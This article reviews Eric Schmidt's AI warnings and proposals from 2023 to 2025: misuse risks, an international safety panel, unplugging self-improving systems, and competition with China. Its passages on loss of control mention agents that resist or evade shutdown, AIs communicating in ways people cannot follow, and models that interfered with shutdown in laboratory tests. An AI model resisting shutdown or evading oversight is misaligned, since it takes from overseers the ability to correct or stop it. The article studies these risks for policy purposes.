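# Eric Schmidt's AI warnings and policy proposals, 2023 to 2025

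## Who Eric Schmidt is and what dangers he warned of

Eric Schmidt (born 1955) is an American businessman and computer engineer who was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and later chaired a US government commission on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. Between 2023 and 2025 he became one of the most quoted people on the dangers of AI. He warned that malicious people could use it to kill on a large scale, and later that AI systems might improve themselves without human direction. He urged governments and companies to take expert advice, be ready to unplug self-improving systems, compete with China, and deter any state from seizing sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

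### From Google to Washington

After 2011 Schmidt stayed on at Google and its parent company Alphabet, as executive chairman until the end of 2017 and as technical adviser until 2020. From 2016 to 2020 he also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technology figures that advises the Pentagon. His more important post for AI policy was as chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a 15-member body that Congress set up in 2018 to advise it and the president on developing AI for national security. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission judged the country unprepared to defend itself or compete with China in AI. It wanted non-defence federal spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

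The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) the same month. His written statement to a Senate forum on AI, *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, described SCSP as a nonpartisan nonprofit that makes recommendations on American competitiveness. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), called it "a privatized version of the AI Commission." Schmidt's family fund pays for it, and the commission's co-chair and executive director helped him form it.

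Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic initiative, in 2017. It makes early bets on exceptional people, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Eric E. Schmidt*. It also indirectly paid the salaries of some staff in the White House science office, as PYMNTS noted in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*.

Schmidt co-wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) and *Genesis* (2024) with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. The first book appeared a year before ChatGPT, and the second came out after Kissinger's death. The two men's friendship began when Schmidt invited Kissinger to Google's headquarters, where, according to Fortune (2026), Kissinger told the staff that their company was a threat to civilisation.

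### The London warning of May 2023

Schmidt gave his best-known warning in London at the Wall Street Journal's CEO Council Summit, a meeting of company heads. Most reporters dated the talk to Wednesday 24 May 2023, including Bove (2023) in *Society’s refusal to have enough babies is what will save it*, which Fortune published that day. The Washington Examiner dated it to Tuesday in *Artificial intelligence poses ‘existential risk’ and could kill many people*.

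Schmidt told the audience that his concern was "actually existential". Business Insider's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI poses an 'existential risk'* (2023) quotes him defining an existential risk as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed". Philosophers usually reserve the term for human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. A pandemic that killed ten million people would meet Schmidt's definition but fall far short of theirs. Showing that AI will not wipe out humanity would therefore not refute his claim. His definition also has no threshold, so it is hard to say when an event meets it.

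Schmidt said AI systems might "reasonably soon" find zero-day exploits, which are attacks that use a software flaw the software's makers do not yet know about, and "discover new kinds of biology". The second phrase is vague, but his later remarks about biological attacks suggest that he had weapons in mind. NDTV also quotes him conceding that all this was "fiction today". He thought the reasoning behind it was probably sound, though, and wanted people to be ready to stop "evil people" from misusing such systems once they existed.

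Schmidt then compared AI with nuclear technology. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is scarce. "We are alive today because it was really hard to get that," he said. He argued that AI has no ingredient so easy to guard and that its spread would be extremely difficult to control. Open-weight models illustrate the problem, because anyone can download their trained parameters (the numbers they have learned) and run them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The contrast with uranium is weaker for new frontier models, because building them takes large numbers of advanced chips, which are also scarce. Schmidt came to support US export controls on those chips.

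He had much less to say about remedies. He did not expect the United States to create a new regulator for AI, according to Android Authority's *People could be 'harmed or killed' by AI without action* (2023), and he called the matter "a broader question for society". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had been more specific at a US Senate hearing earlier that month. He proposed that the government license companies building AI above a certain level of capability, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS) report on Schmidt's talk.

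Schmidt's alarm in the London talk was about deliberate killing, and he did not extend it to every social effect of AI. The remarks Bove recorded suggest that he was fairly hopeful about jobs. He expected falling birth rates to cause a shortage of workers for at least 30 years, and he thought AI would on balance help fill the gap, though with some job losses along the way. Android Authority, however, listed massive job losses among his worries.

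Brian Mullins, chief executive of the AI company Mind Foundry, found even that warning overdone. He told Verdict that the "level of hyperbole" around AI was making the debate irrational and would not lead to solutions. His complaint was about tone and left open whether AI would be able to find zero-day exploits.

### "Extreme risk" and the Bin Laden scenario

Six months later Schmidt gave a timeframe for the danger, which he seldom did. On 28 November 2023, at a summit in Washington held by the news outlet Axios, he said that the guardrails companies build into their products "aren't enough" to control capabilities that could endanger humanity within five to ten years. That window runs from late 2028 to late 2033. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2023) reproduces the Axios summary.

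Reporters in London quoted Schmidt as saying "existential". A second phrase attributed to him, "extreme risk", probably comes from a February 2025 interview with the BBC radio programme *Today*. LBC's *Former Google boss warns of ‘extreme risk’ from terrorists posed by AI* (2025), dated 13 February, reported the phrase the morning after he spoke or very soon after. Schmidt was in Paris, where an international AI summit had just ended with the United States and Britain refusing to sign the closing agreement.

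In the BBC's *Ex-Google boss fears for AI 'Bin Laden scenario'*, Schmidt gave a clearer idea of who the "evil people" of 2023 might be. He named North Korea, Iran "or even Russia" as states that could adopt the technology quickly enough to do real harm with it. He also described what he called the Osama Bin Laden scenario, after the organiser of the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which a "truly evil person" takes over some part of modern life and uses it against innocent people, and the weapon he mentioned was a biological one.

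Schmidt conflated the threats from states and lone terrorists, which are rather different. A government already has laboratories, trained staff and money, so AI would mainly save it time. A small group lacks expertise, which a capable model might supply. A government can also be deterred because it has territory and leaders to lose, while someone like Bin Laden may not care about such losses. A policy aimed at one threat may therefore do little about the other.

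Schmidt's position on regulation had changed since London. He told the BBC that governments needed to understand what AI developers, himself included, were doing and "keep their eye on us". He thought technology leaders understood their impact but might weigh values differently from a government. He also warned that heavy regulation meant the AI revolution would not be invented in Europe, but did not say at what point oversight becomes over-regulation.

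### How to test the warnings

Schmidt's two examples are both cases of misuse, in which AI makes a person who wants to do harm more capable. Loss of control is a different danger that can occur without anyone intending harm. It mainly concerns AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal rather than only answer questions. An agent might pursue something its makers never intended and resist or evade their attempts to stop it. The worry grows as systems approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and further still with superintelligence. The remedies also differ. Pulling the plug, which Schmidt later recommended for self-improving systems, might stop a runaway agent in a company's data centre, but it would not stop a terrorist who has downloaded a model.

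On misuse, Schmidt predicts that AI will be able to find zero-day exploits and discover new biology, and that someone will use these abilities to hurt a great many people. The first prediction would look wrong if years of progress left AI no better at such work than ordinary software tools. A long period in which dangerous capabilities were widely available and defenders still kept ahead would be evidence against the second. The phrase "reasonably soon" in his London warning sets no deadline for either prediction, so that version could never be fully disproved. The November 2023 version could be, but not before late 2033.

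Later events have supported Schmidt's prediction about AI capabilities. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two of the leading AI developers, disclosed that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, so they are not strictly zero-day exploits, which use a mistake in a particular program that its maker can patch. If anything, they are harder to discover than the exploits Schmidt predicted. Fixing them requires replacing the algorithms, and both companies have moved up the date for switching their own systems to newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

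This is still not the harm Schmidt described. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The developers found them themselves, promptly told the US government, and consulted it on what to publish and when. They said they test their models for such abilities before release, partly because early discovery gives defenders time to act. That is close to the readiness Schmidt asked for in London. It is unclear how long this head start will last, and the companies noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Schmidt's point about uranium applies here, because nobody can lock up a mathematical weakness that another team with a good enough model can find.

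The biology example is harder to judge because "new kinds of biology" could mean almost anything. Specialised AI models such as RFdiffusion design proteins that do not occur in nature, and some of those proteins have bound their targets in laboratory tests. On a loose reading, that counts as new biology. But drug researchers routinely try to make proteins that bind to targets, and such a protein is very different from a pathogen that spreads between people. A weapon would also have to be produced, tested and delivered, and success in protein design does not show whether AI makes those steps easier for a person without training. Schmidt's biological warning therefore has weaker support than his warning about computer security.

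### His money and his advice

Schmidt has large investments in the technology he advises on. Venture funds that he runs or has a stake in had invested in at least 57 AI companies, according to PYMNTS. The funds made more than 50 AI investments while he chaired the NSCAI, according to an October 2022 CNBC investigation excerpted in Slashdot's *Google's Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments*. He has backed military start-ups, including makers of drones and counter-drone systems. He also took part in Anthropic's first large funding round, which the company announced on 28 May 2021 (Anthropic, 2021), after the NSCAI had delivered its final report but before it closed.

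In December 2022, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, that Schmidt had a "clear conflict of interest" because the commission he chaired urged the government to spend far more on AI while he and his business partners had over $2 billion in AI companies (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2022). One was Rebellion Defense, which Schmidt's venture firm Innovation Endeavors had backed and which the US Air Force selected for contracts worth up to $950 million. Another, Duality Technologies, won work from the Pentagon's research agency while he still chaired the commission. Warren asked Austin whether Schmidt had received waivers from the ethics rules and whether anyone had told him to sell his investments or step aside. In the accompanying press release, *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO’s Conflicts of Interest* (2022), she said such dealings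 "create the appearance" of influence-peddling. Her evidence came largely from CNBC and the news site Protocol, so the letter gives their reporting political support more than independent confirmation.

Winters objected to the secrecy as well as the holdings. When Schmidt joined the commission, he filed a 38-page disclosure of possible financial conflicts of interest, far longer than those of his colleagues. The government withheld all of it when EPIC requested it under freedom-of-information law, and EPIC had to sue before the commission opened its meetings and records to the public. Winters also thought the financial interests had influenced the commission's work, because the commissioners asked for money for AI research but made no specific recommendations to protect individuals from harm from AI.

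A spokesperson for Schmidt told CNBC, in a report excerpted by Slashdot, that he had given "full compliance on everything". Warren acknowledged in her letter that he had disclosed to the government one of the investments at issue, in the logistics company Beacon. Schmidt's spokesperson and his critics could both be right, because an official can file every form correctly while the public, which never sees the forms, cannot judge the official's advice.

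Schmidt's financial interest gives him a reason to favour federal spending on AI, military use of it and light regulation, so readers should want independent grounds for those recommendations. It explains his warnings less well, because a frightened legislature might restrict the companies he owns, although fear of hostile states can also help to sell defence technology. His investments have no bearing on whether an AI system can find a security flaw, but part of the best evidence for that warning comes from Anthropic, a company he helped to fund. That evidence has some outside support, since the US government, according to the Anthropic and OpenAI statement, referred to the discoveries in its own announcement three days earlier.

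The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* reports that in 2019, while he was leading the commission and warning of China's "autocratic agenda", his private foundation put $17 million into an investment with links to China. Emails the group obtained show an employee of Schmidt Futures asking commission staff whom he should meet on a trip to China to discuss AI "in a personal capacity". Schmidt and Schmidt Futures did not immediately respond when Quartz asked about the findings, and a spokesperson for the investment firm Hillhouse denied that the portfolio held any Chinese AI companies. If the group is right, he had money on both sides of the rivalry, which makes it harder to argue that his hostility to Chinese AI simply followed his investments.

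## Who should oversee advanced AI and when to unplug it

Schmidt first argued that the companies building AI should oversee it. Fortune (2023) reported that in April 2023 he said any government response would be "clumsy" because so few officials understood the technology, and that industry should try voluntary guidelines first. He made the same case on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 14 May, ten days before his London warning. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate*, quotes him saying that no one in government "could get it right", and objects that the companies have a clear conflict of interest.

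Schmidt did want some limits. He hoped the leading companies would agree among themselves to avoid a "race to the bottom", and he wanted countries to agree on which behaviours were worst (Hetzner, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*). But a company can gain by breaking a voluntary agreement, and nobody has the authority to punish it for doing so.

By October 2023 Schmidt thought governments would need to lead on regulation, according to the Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023). He spoke of "extreme risks" if OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had no guardrails and their financial incentives did not match human values. He was evidently using that phrase well before his 2025 BBC interview. He still believed lawmakers did not understand AI. In May he had taken that as a reason to leave the rules to industry, but now he proposed a way to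 inform them.

### An IPCC for AI

On 19 October 2023 Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, published an article in the Financial Times (full text in Suleyman 2023, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*). They proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS), modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments but does none itself. Computer scientists and researchers would run the panel, with no political appointees or diplomats in charge. They would tell governments which models existed, what each could do, who was using them and where the technology might be in three years. The panel would make no policy proposals, which the two men thought would keep it impartial and cheap.

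Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out a longer list of design principles. Its seven authors included Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Under the proposal, the panel would avoid acquiring any regulatory authority and would protect companies' intellectual property so that they would feel safe sharing detailed information. It would also help to produce measurements where no agreed ones existed, which is closer to original research than the Financial Times article allowed. The proposal left funding, governance and international support for further discussion, although a panel's independence depends largely on who pays for it and who appoints its members.

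Every step of the plan is voluntary. Companies share what they know, experts assess it and publish their findings, and each government decides what to do. Nobody would be required to act if the panel found that a model was dangerous.

Industry influence is an obvious worry, since Suleyman, Amodei and Schmidt all had business interests in AI. The panel would also depend on companies for knowledge of unreleased models. Schmidt and Suleyman answered that a trusted body would create an expectation of openness and could collect public information where companies refused access. But public information might help little. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models, and a panel without inside access would have learned of these weaknesses when everyone else did.

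An opinion article for Fox News attacked the IPCC as a model. It argued that political representatives shape the IPCC's final reports, that the summaries favour alarming scenarios, that China would not cooperate in good faith, and that no small group can grasp knowledge scattered among engineers, users and entrepreneurs. The last argument is strongest against central planning, which IPAIS would not have done. Finding out what an existing model can do is much easier than directing an industry. The argument has more force against three-year forecasts, because forecasters would have to anticipate inventions. Whether politics would distort the reports depends on who approves the final text, which Suleyman and colleagues had not settled.

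The panel's lack of power was deliberate. States may accept an advisory panel even if they would never accept an international regulator, and rivals can read the same report without giving anything up. Speed is a harder problem, because the IPCC takes five to seven years to complete each full assessment and AI models can change a great deal in a single year.

### The panels that now exist

Two bodies now do much of what Schmidt proposed. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after hosting a summit on AI safety in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates between them that partly address the complaint about slowness. The report covers only the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations, so it is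 closer in scope to IPAIS than the other body is.

The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, reports that it has 40 members from academia, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, who serve until February 2029 and report every year. The panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, according to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. The news agency AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, said the panel aims to be to AI what the IPCC is to global warming.

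The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers opportunities and social effects as well as risks. At its release, one senior official stressed displaced workers and widening inequality. Schmidt and his co-authors had wanted their proposed body to concentrate on safety and security and leave such matters to others. The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity and are independent of governments and companies, according to the digital policy project CADE. This rule is useful, but an AI company could still influence a member it employs.

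The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and China and Russia voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). In the Fox News article, China was expected to be the difficult partner. China gave up little by voting in favour, and its vote does not show what its companies will share. The American vote matters more in practice, because many of the leading developers are American and the panel cannot force them to give it access.

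### From agents to the plug

An annual report suits a danger that builds slowly. Schmidt's other remedy, switching AI systems off, is for recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a stronger one.

Schmidt had already discussed unplugging AI in a Harvard talk called "Our AI Future: Hopes and Hurdles Ahead". Nikola, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, posted the passage without a date. The talk was probably Schmidt's conversation with the political scientist Graham Allison at the university's JFK Forum, which the Harvard Gazette covered in October 2023. If so, he made the remark in the same month as his panel proposal.

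Schmidt expected AGI within a few years. Some years after that, he said, computers would start talking to each other, probably in a language people could not understand, and their collective intelligence would rise very fast. "We're going to unplug them all," he said. In a scenario he imagined, an evil person tells a computer to learn everything. The computer learns that it needs electricity, decides it needs more, and hacks into a hospital to take it. The scenario combines misuse with loss of control, because a malicious person starts it but nobody orders the attack on the hospital. Schmidt said most people in the industry who had thought about it expected "a very serious regulatory response" once self-improvement began, and that this made sense to him.

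Schmidt explained the danger at more length in a 2024 interview with Noema, *Mapping AI’s Rapid Advance*. When Gardels, the interviewer, asked him when to stop, Schmidt answered that the limit was when agents communicate and act in ways people do not understand. He expected this to happen within five years. News sites were still circulating this advice in September 2026. The quotations in Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026) match the Noema interview so closely that they are probably not new.

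The most quoted version comes from ABC's *This Week* on 15 December 2024. *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* (Confino, 2024) reports his prediction that agents built for particular tasks would give way to systems that make their own decisions. Eventually, Schmidt said, someone tells the computer to "learn everything and do everything". Once the system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it", and somebody had better have a "hand on the plug". This is weaker than the Harvard remark because it doesn't commit anyone to unplugging the system.

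Each of these steps makes oversight harder. If an agent has a set task, a person can compare the result with the request. With an open-ended goal, the system chooses intermediate aims that nobody has approved in advance, such as getting more electricity. Once the system also improves itself, earlier safety tests may no longer apply to it.

Schmidt also told ABC that technologists should not be the only ones deciding, a view he credited to Kissinger. Two days earlier, in PBS's *Are We Ready for the AI Revolution?* (2024), he explained that he and his colleagues had not foreseen the harms of social media, and that he thought people from outside technology might have. This was a marked change from his claim in May 2023 that only insiders could judge what was possible. Yet he also told PBS that the United States should let AI innovation happen as fast as it could, and he predicted that the incoming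 Trump administration would start with no regulation.

### Turning the remark into a procedure

Schmidt described switching off an AI system but left open most of the other steps needed to act on his advice. Someone would have to measure how far the system was improving itself and report the result to a person with the power to stop it, who would give the order. Engineers would then cut the system off from its chips and check that no copy was running elsewhere. Later, someone would have to decide whether to switch it back on.

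The trigger for unplugging AI is the least settled part of Schmidt's proposal, because he has used "self-improvement" in different senses. In a transcript on the page *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, which appears to date from April 2025, he says that computers were generating around 10 to 20% of the code in the research programmes of laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. "That's called recursive self improvement," he said. City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control* quotes him at an event held by SCSP, his think tank, saying that computers "are now doing self-improvement".

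In December 2025, Schmidt told another Harvard audience that recursive self-improvement "is not true today" and that he expected it within four years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). He was using a narrower definition than in the spring, when he counted any AI help with building AI. In December he meant a system that learns without anyone telling it to. The time to think about unplugging had already come under the spring definition but was still years away under the December one. Schmidt conceded at Harvard that people had not agreed where the stopping point lies.

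His other test, agents using a language people cannot follow, is easier to monitor because engineers can read the messages. But agents could improve themselves while writing clear English, and an odd shorthand between two agents might be harmless. Opacity alone cannot be the trigger either, because by Schmidt's own account AI systems would already have failed that test. Al-Sibai notes that he told a House committee in May 2023 that they "by definition" cannot explain themselves. He also told Gardels that abilities would accumulate month by month, with no single day of realisation. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold in advance, and any exact number will be somewhat arbitrary.

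Schmidt told Gardels that private companies should verify what developers claim, because such companies can hire the right people, and that in practice AI would check AI. A new model may have learned something that no human examiner would think to ask about. According to The Hill's *Former Google CEO*, he repeated on ABC that people would not be able to police AI but that AI systems should be able to. Using AI to check AI helps with the volume of work, but somebody still has to establish that the checking system is reliable, and a verifier paid by the developers has a reason to go easy on them.

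In Schmidt's account, nobody clearly has the authority to order an AI system unplugged. A chief executive can shut one down within hours but loses money and falls behind competitors by doing so. A government could order every company under its jurisdiction to stop, if it had a law that allowed this and officials who could understand the evidence. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

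"The plug" is also a simplification. A model can run in many data centres at once, so switching off one data centre leaves copies running in the others. If the same model serves customers, a complete shutdown would disrupt businesses and perhaps hospitals that rely on it. A narrower order could stop only the training runs and the agents doing AI research. In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the shutdown control has to be somewhere the model cannot access.

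Schmidt opposed a six-month pause in AI development in April 2023 because it would "simply benefit China", and the same objection applies to an American company that unplugs its best system alone. He suggested to Gardels a "no-surprise rule", under which the United States and China would tell each other before training something completely new. This could calm suspicions, but it would oblige neither country to stop. Schmidt admitted that neither side had a proposal it could act on. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, turned to deterrence because the three did not trust voluntary halts to hold.

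Schmidt did not say how a halted system would be restarted, but his comparison with biology suggests one possibility. Laboratories handle germs at four biosafety levels, with stricter containment for more dangerous ones, and he wanted something similar for powerful training runs. A halted system might restart under tighter containment and return to normal use only after passing tests set in advance. Without such tests, the people who ordered the halt would have to argue over the terms of the restart while competitors caught up.

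### How much progress fits into a review

The time available to oversee or unplug advanced AI depends on how fast the research is moving. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research done by a population of AI systems with full autonomy, rather than by people with AI assistance. In their example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that matches a top human researcher and works 100 times as fast. Schmidt gave a less specific version on a 2026 podcast transcribed by The Singju Post, in which a company with a thousand AI researchers switches on as many research agents as its electricity supply can power.

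Multiplying the two figures gives the labour of a million researchers, but progress would not be a million times faster, because experiments need chips and training runs take time regardless of the number of researchers. If a tenth of the process cannot go any faster, the overall speedup cannot exceed tenfold. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that even a tenfold speedup would fit ten years of progress into one.

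At a tenfold speedup, a three-month safety review would span two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Reviewers would have to finish in about nine days to let no more than three months' worth of progress pass. An annual report like the UN panel's would arrive after a decade's worth of progress. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured anything like it, but much smaller speedups would still strain a committee. The calculation also assumes that research continues during the review. If the developer unplugs the system before the review, its own research stops, and the time pressure comes from any rival that keeps going.

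### The trigger in 2026

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, gives figures close to the measurement Schmidt's procedure needs. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate therefore doubled in seven months, less than the time between an annual panel's reports. It varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

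Schmidt's looser 2025 definition would have been met long before this. Intelligence recursion is a much stricter standard, and these figures do not meet it because people were still choosing and assigning the tasks. The 46% is also a share of those tasks, not of all OpenAI's research, and it does not provide an overall speedup for the arithmetic above. A regulator who wanted a trigger would have to decide whether to track the average or the strongest area, since the two could cross a threshold many months apart.

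The same publication suggests that unplugging AI is becoming more disruptive. The median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so switching off the research agents would interrupt the human researchers' work too. A company that depends this heavily on its agents has more reason to delay the decision.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) gives an example of a company choosing to slow down. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (keeping a model's behaviour in line with what its developers intend). It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, though smaller-scale research continued. That September, *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels,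 2026) had described the choice as pacing the frontier or pulling the plug, and Anthropic chose to pace it.

Anthropic's decision fills some of the gaps in Schmidt's advice. The company gave the order itself, set an earliest date for resuming training and named a condition for resuming releases. But Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so the decision does not show what would trigger an emergency stop, and it did not bind any competitor. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. This allows a fixed period for checks just before a new model starts helping to build its successor, the point at which Schmidt wanted someone ready to unplug it. Two weeks is a short time to examine a new model, but a rival moving at the paper's tenfold pace would make about 20 weeks' worth of progress in that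 time.

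## Competing with China and the withdrawn Stanford talk

Schmidt usually responds to proposals for slowing AI down by saying that China would keep going. The strength of that argument depends on how far ahead the United States is, and his estimates of the lead changed a good deal between 2023 and 2025.

| Date | Occasion | US lead over China | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Interview about a proposed pause | No figure | A pause would "simply benefit China" |
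| May 2023 | House committee on China | "Still ahead", no figure | Other countries were trying to catch up |
| April 2024 | Stanford class | "A couple of years", likely to grow | Limits on chip sales to China |
| December 2024 | ABC interview | China had caught up | "Remarkable" Chinese progress |
| April 2025 | House energy committee | "Fragile" and shrinking, no figure | Chinese state investment, talent and new models |
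| August 2025 | *New York Times* article | At risk, no figure | Silicon Valley's fixation on superhuman AI |
| December 2025 | Harvard event | Mixed | China lacked finance but led in open-source AI |

### The six-month pause

China was not always Schmidt's main theme. In his *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2023), submitted to a House subcommittee that March, he wrote about bias, security and the accountability of online platforms, and did not mention China. (He had ChatGPT draft part of the statement to show what it could do.)

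A month later, Schmidt opposed a pause in AI development solely because of China. An open letter signed by Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others had asked companies to stop developing complex AI systems for six months. Schmidt said the letter's concerns "could be understated", because models behave in ways nobody understands as they get bigger. Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*, reports that he wanted everyone to meet as soon as possible to discuss guardrails instead.

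On 17 May he told the House committee on China that the United States was "still ahead", according to Fox News' *Former Google CEO says AI at 'center' of technology competition*. He gave no figure for the lead until April 2024, when he told a Stanford class that it was a couple of years. If that was right, a six-month pause in 2023 would have used up roughly a quarter of the lead, which is a real loss, but the United States would still have been ahead. His objection is stronger against a pause that governments might keep extending, or one that China had promised to join but nobody could verify.

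### What happened at Stanford

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson interviewed Schmidt in front of his Stanford class on AI and the economy. Stanford's School of Engineering posted the video on YouTube on 13 August 2024 and took it down at Schmidt's request after it went viral, according to Shibu in Entrepreneur. Tech.co reported that it had more than 40,000 views before it became private. The university published the video openly, although people often describe it as leaked.

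The course syllabus, Brynjolfsson (2024), *The AI Awakening*, schedules Schmidt's talk for 9 April 2024. A third-party transcript titled *The Age of AI* (also the title of his book) supports that date. In it, a speaker says "Reed" is coming "two weeks from now", and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman was due on 23 April. Schmidt also describes American aid to Ukraine as still blocked, and Congress passed it later that month. His estimate of the lead over China was therefore four months old when the public heard it. News sites gave later dates for the talk. Quartz put it in July, and Tech.co put it on the Wednesday after the video appeared, which is impossible.

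The transcript has errors and no speaker labels, but its main points match the labelled extracts in Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements*. Schmidt expected three technologies to come together within a year or two and to affect the world more than social media had: AI agents, much larger context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and "text to action", which turns a plain-language request into a working program. His example of an agent was ChemCrow, a system that proposes chemistry hypotheses, has a laboratory test them overnight and learns from the results.

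Schmidt was struck by how much money the big AI companies told him they needed, which ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion. Sam Altman thought the figure was about $300 billion, maybe more. Schmidt had calculated how much electricity this would take, concluded that the United States did not have enough, and told the White House that it needed to become "best friends with Canada", which has plenty of hydropower. He thought the gap between the three leading models and everyone else was growing, though six months earlier he had thought it was shrinking. "Every six months I oscillate," he said, which is a reason to treat all his estimates with caution.

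On China, Schmidt summed up his commission's 752-page report as "we're ahead, we need to stay ahead, and we need lots of money". He estimated that the US led in the most advanced chips by roughly ten years. He guessed that the lead in AI would grow by "a few more years" because the US government had stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China.

The remarks that made news were about Google and TikTok. When Brynjolfsson asked why Google had lost the initiative to OpenAI, Schmidt said the company had decided work-life balance was "more important than winning". To illustrate text to action, he suggested that if the government banned TikTok, each student should tell an AI to copy it, "steal all the users, steal all the music" and release the result. *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt advised students to steal TikTok's IP* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) treated this as advice. Schmidt said later in the class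 that he was not arguing for illegal theft. But he added that a successful entrepreneur would hire lawyers to "clean the mess up", and that the theft would not matter if nobody used the product, so the headline was not very unfair.

Schmidt withdrew only the comment about Google, telling the Wall Street Journal, "I misspoke about Google and their work hours" (Royle, 2024). He seems not to have changed his mind about hard work, since Fortune (2025) covered his views on work-life balance again a year later, in an article that also discussed "996", the Chinese schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week.

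Schmidt's remarks on safety were not in the headlines. He led an informal group that had advised the Biden administration on its 2023 executive order on AI. The group had spent a year on the problem of dangers that no examiner would think to ask about, and it proposed that developers report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to the government. Schmidt admitted that the number was arbitrary, and he expected such thresholds to stop working once developers could train parts of a model separately and join them. The threshold was still more precise than any trigger in his later advice about unplugging AI systems, although crossing it required only a report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

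### How large the gap is

Eight months after the Stanford class, Schmidt told ABC that China had caught up. He had predicted the opposite in the class, and the chip restrictions that were supposed to widen the US lead were still in force. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), submitted to the House Energy and Commerce Committee that April, he wrote that the United States held an edge but that "the gap is closing", which is hard to reconcile with what he had told ABC. He thought China was "out-organizing us as a nation", and he took the language model DeepSeek-V3 as a sign that the country had moved beyond imitation.

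Schmidt's claims about the gap are easier to check now that researchers measure it in days. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

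Such comparisons suggest that Schmidt was right about the direction in the winter of 2024 to 2025, but a little early. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was 9.8 months behind on the index used in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. DeepSeek-R1, released in January, was only 130 days behind by Raschka's calculation. The two calculations use different indexes, so the size of the drop is approximate. Still, it was too strong to say in December that China had "caught up", and within weeks an estimate of "a couple of years" would have been much too long.

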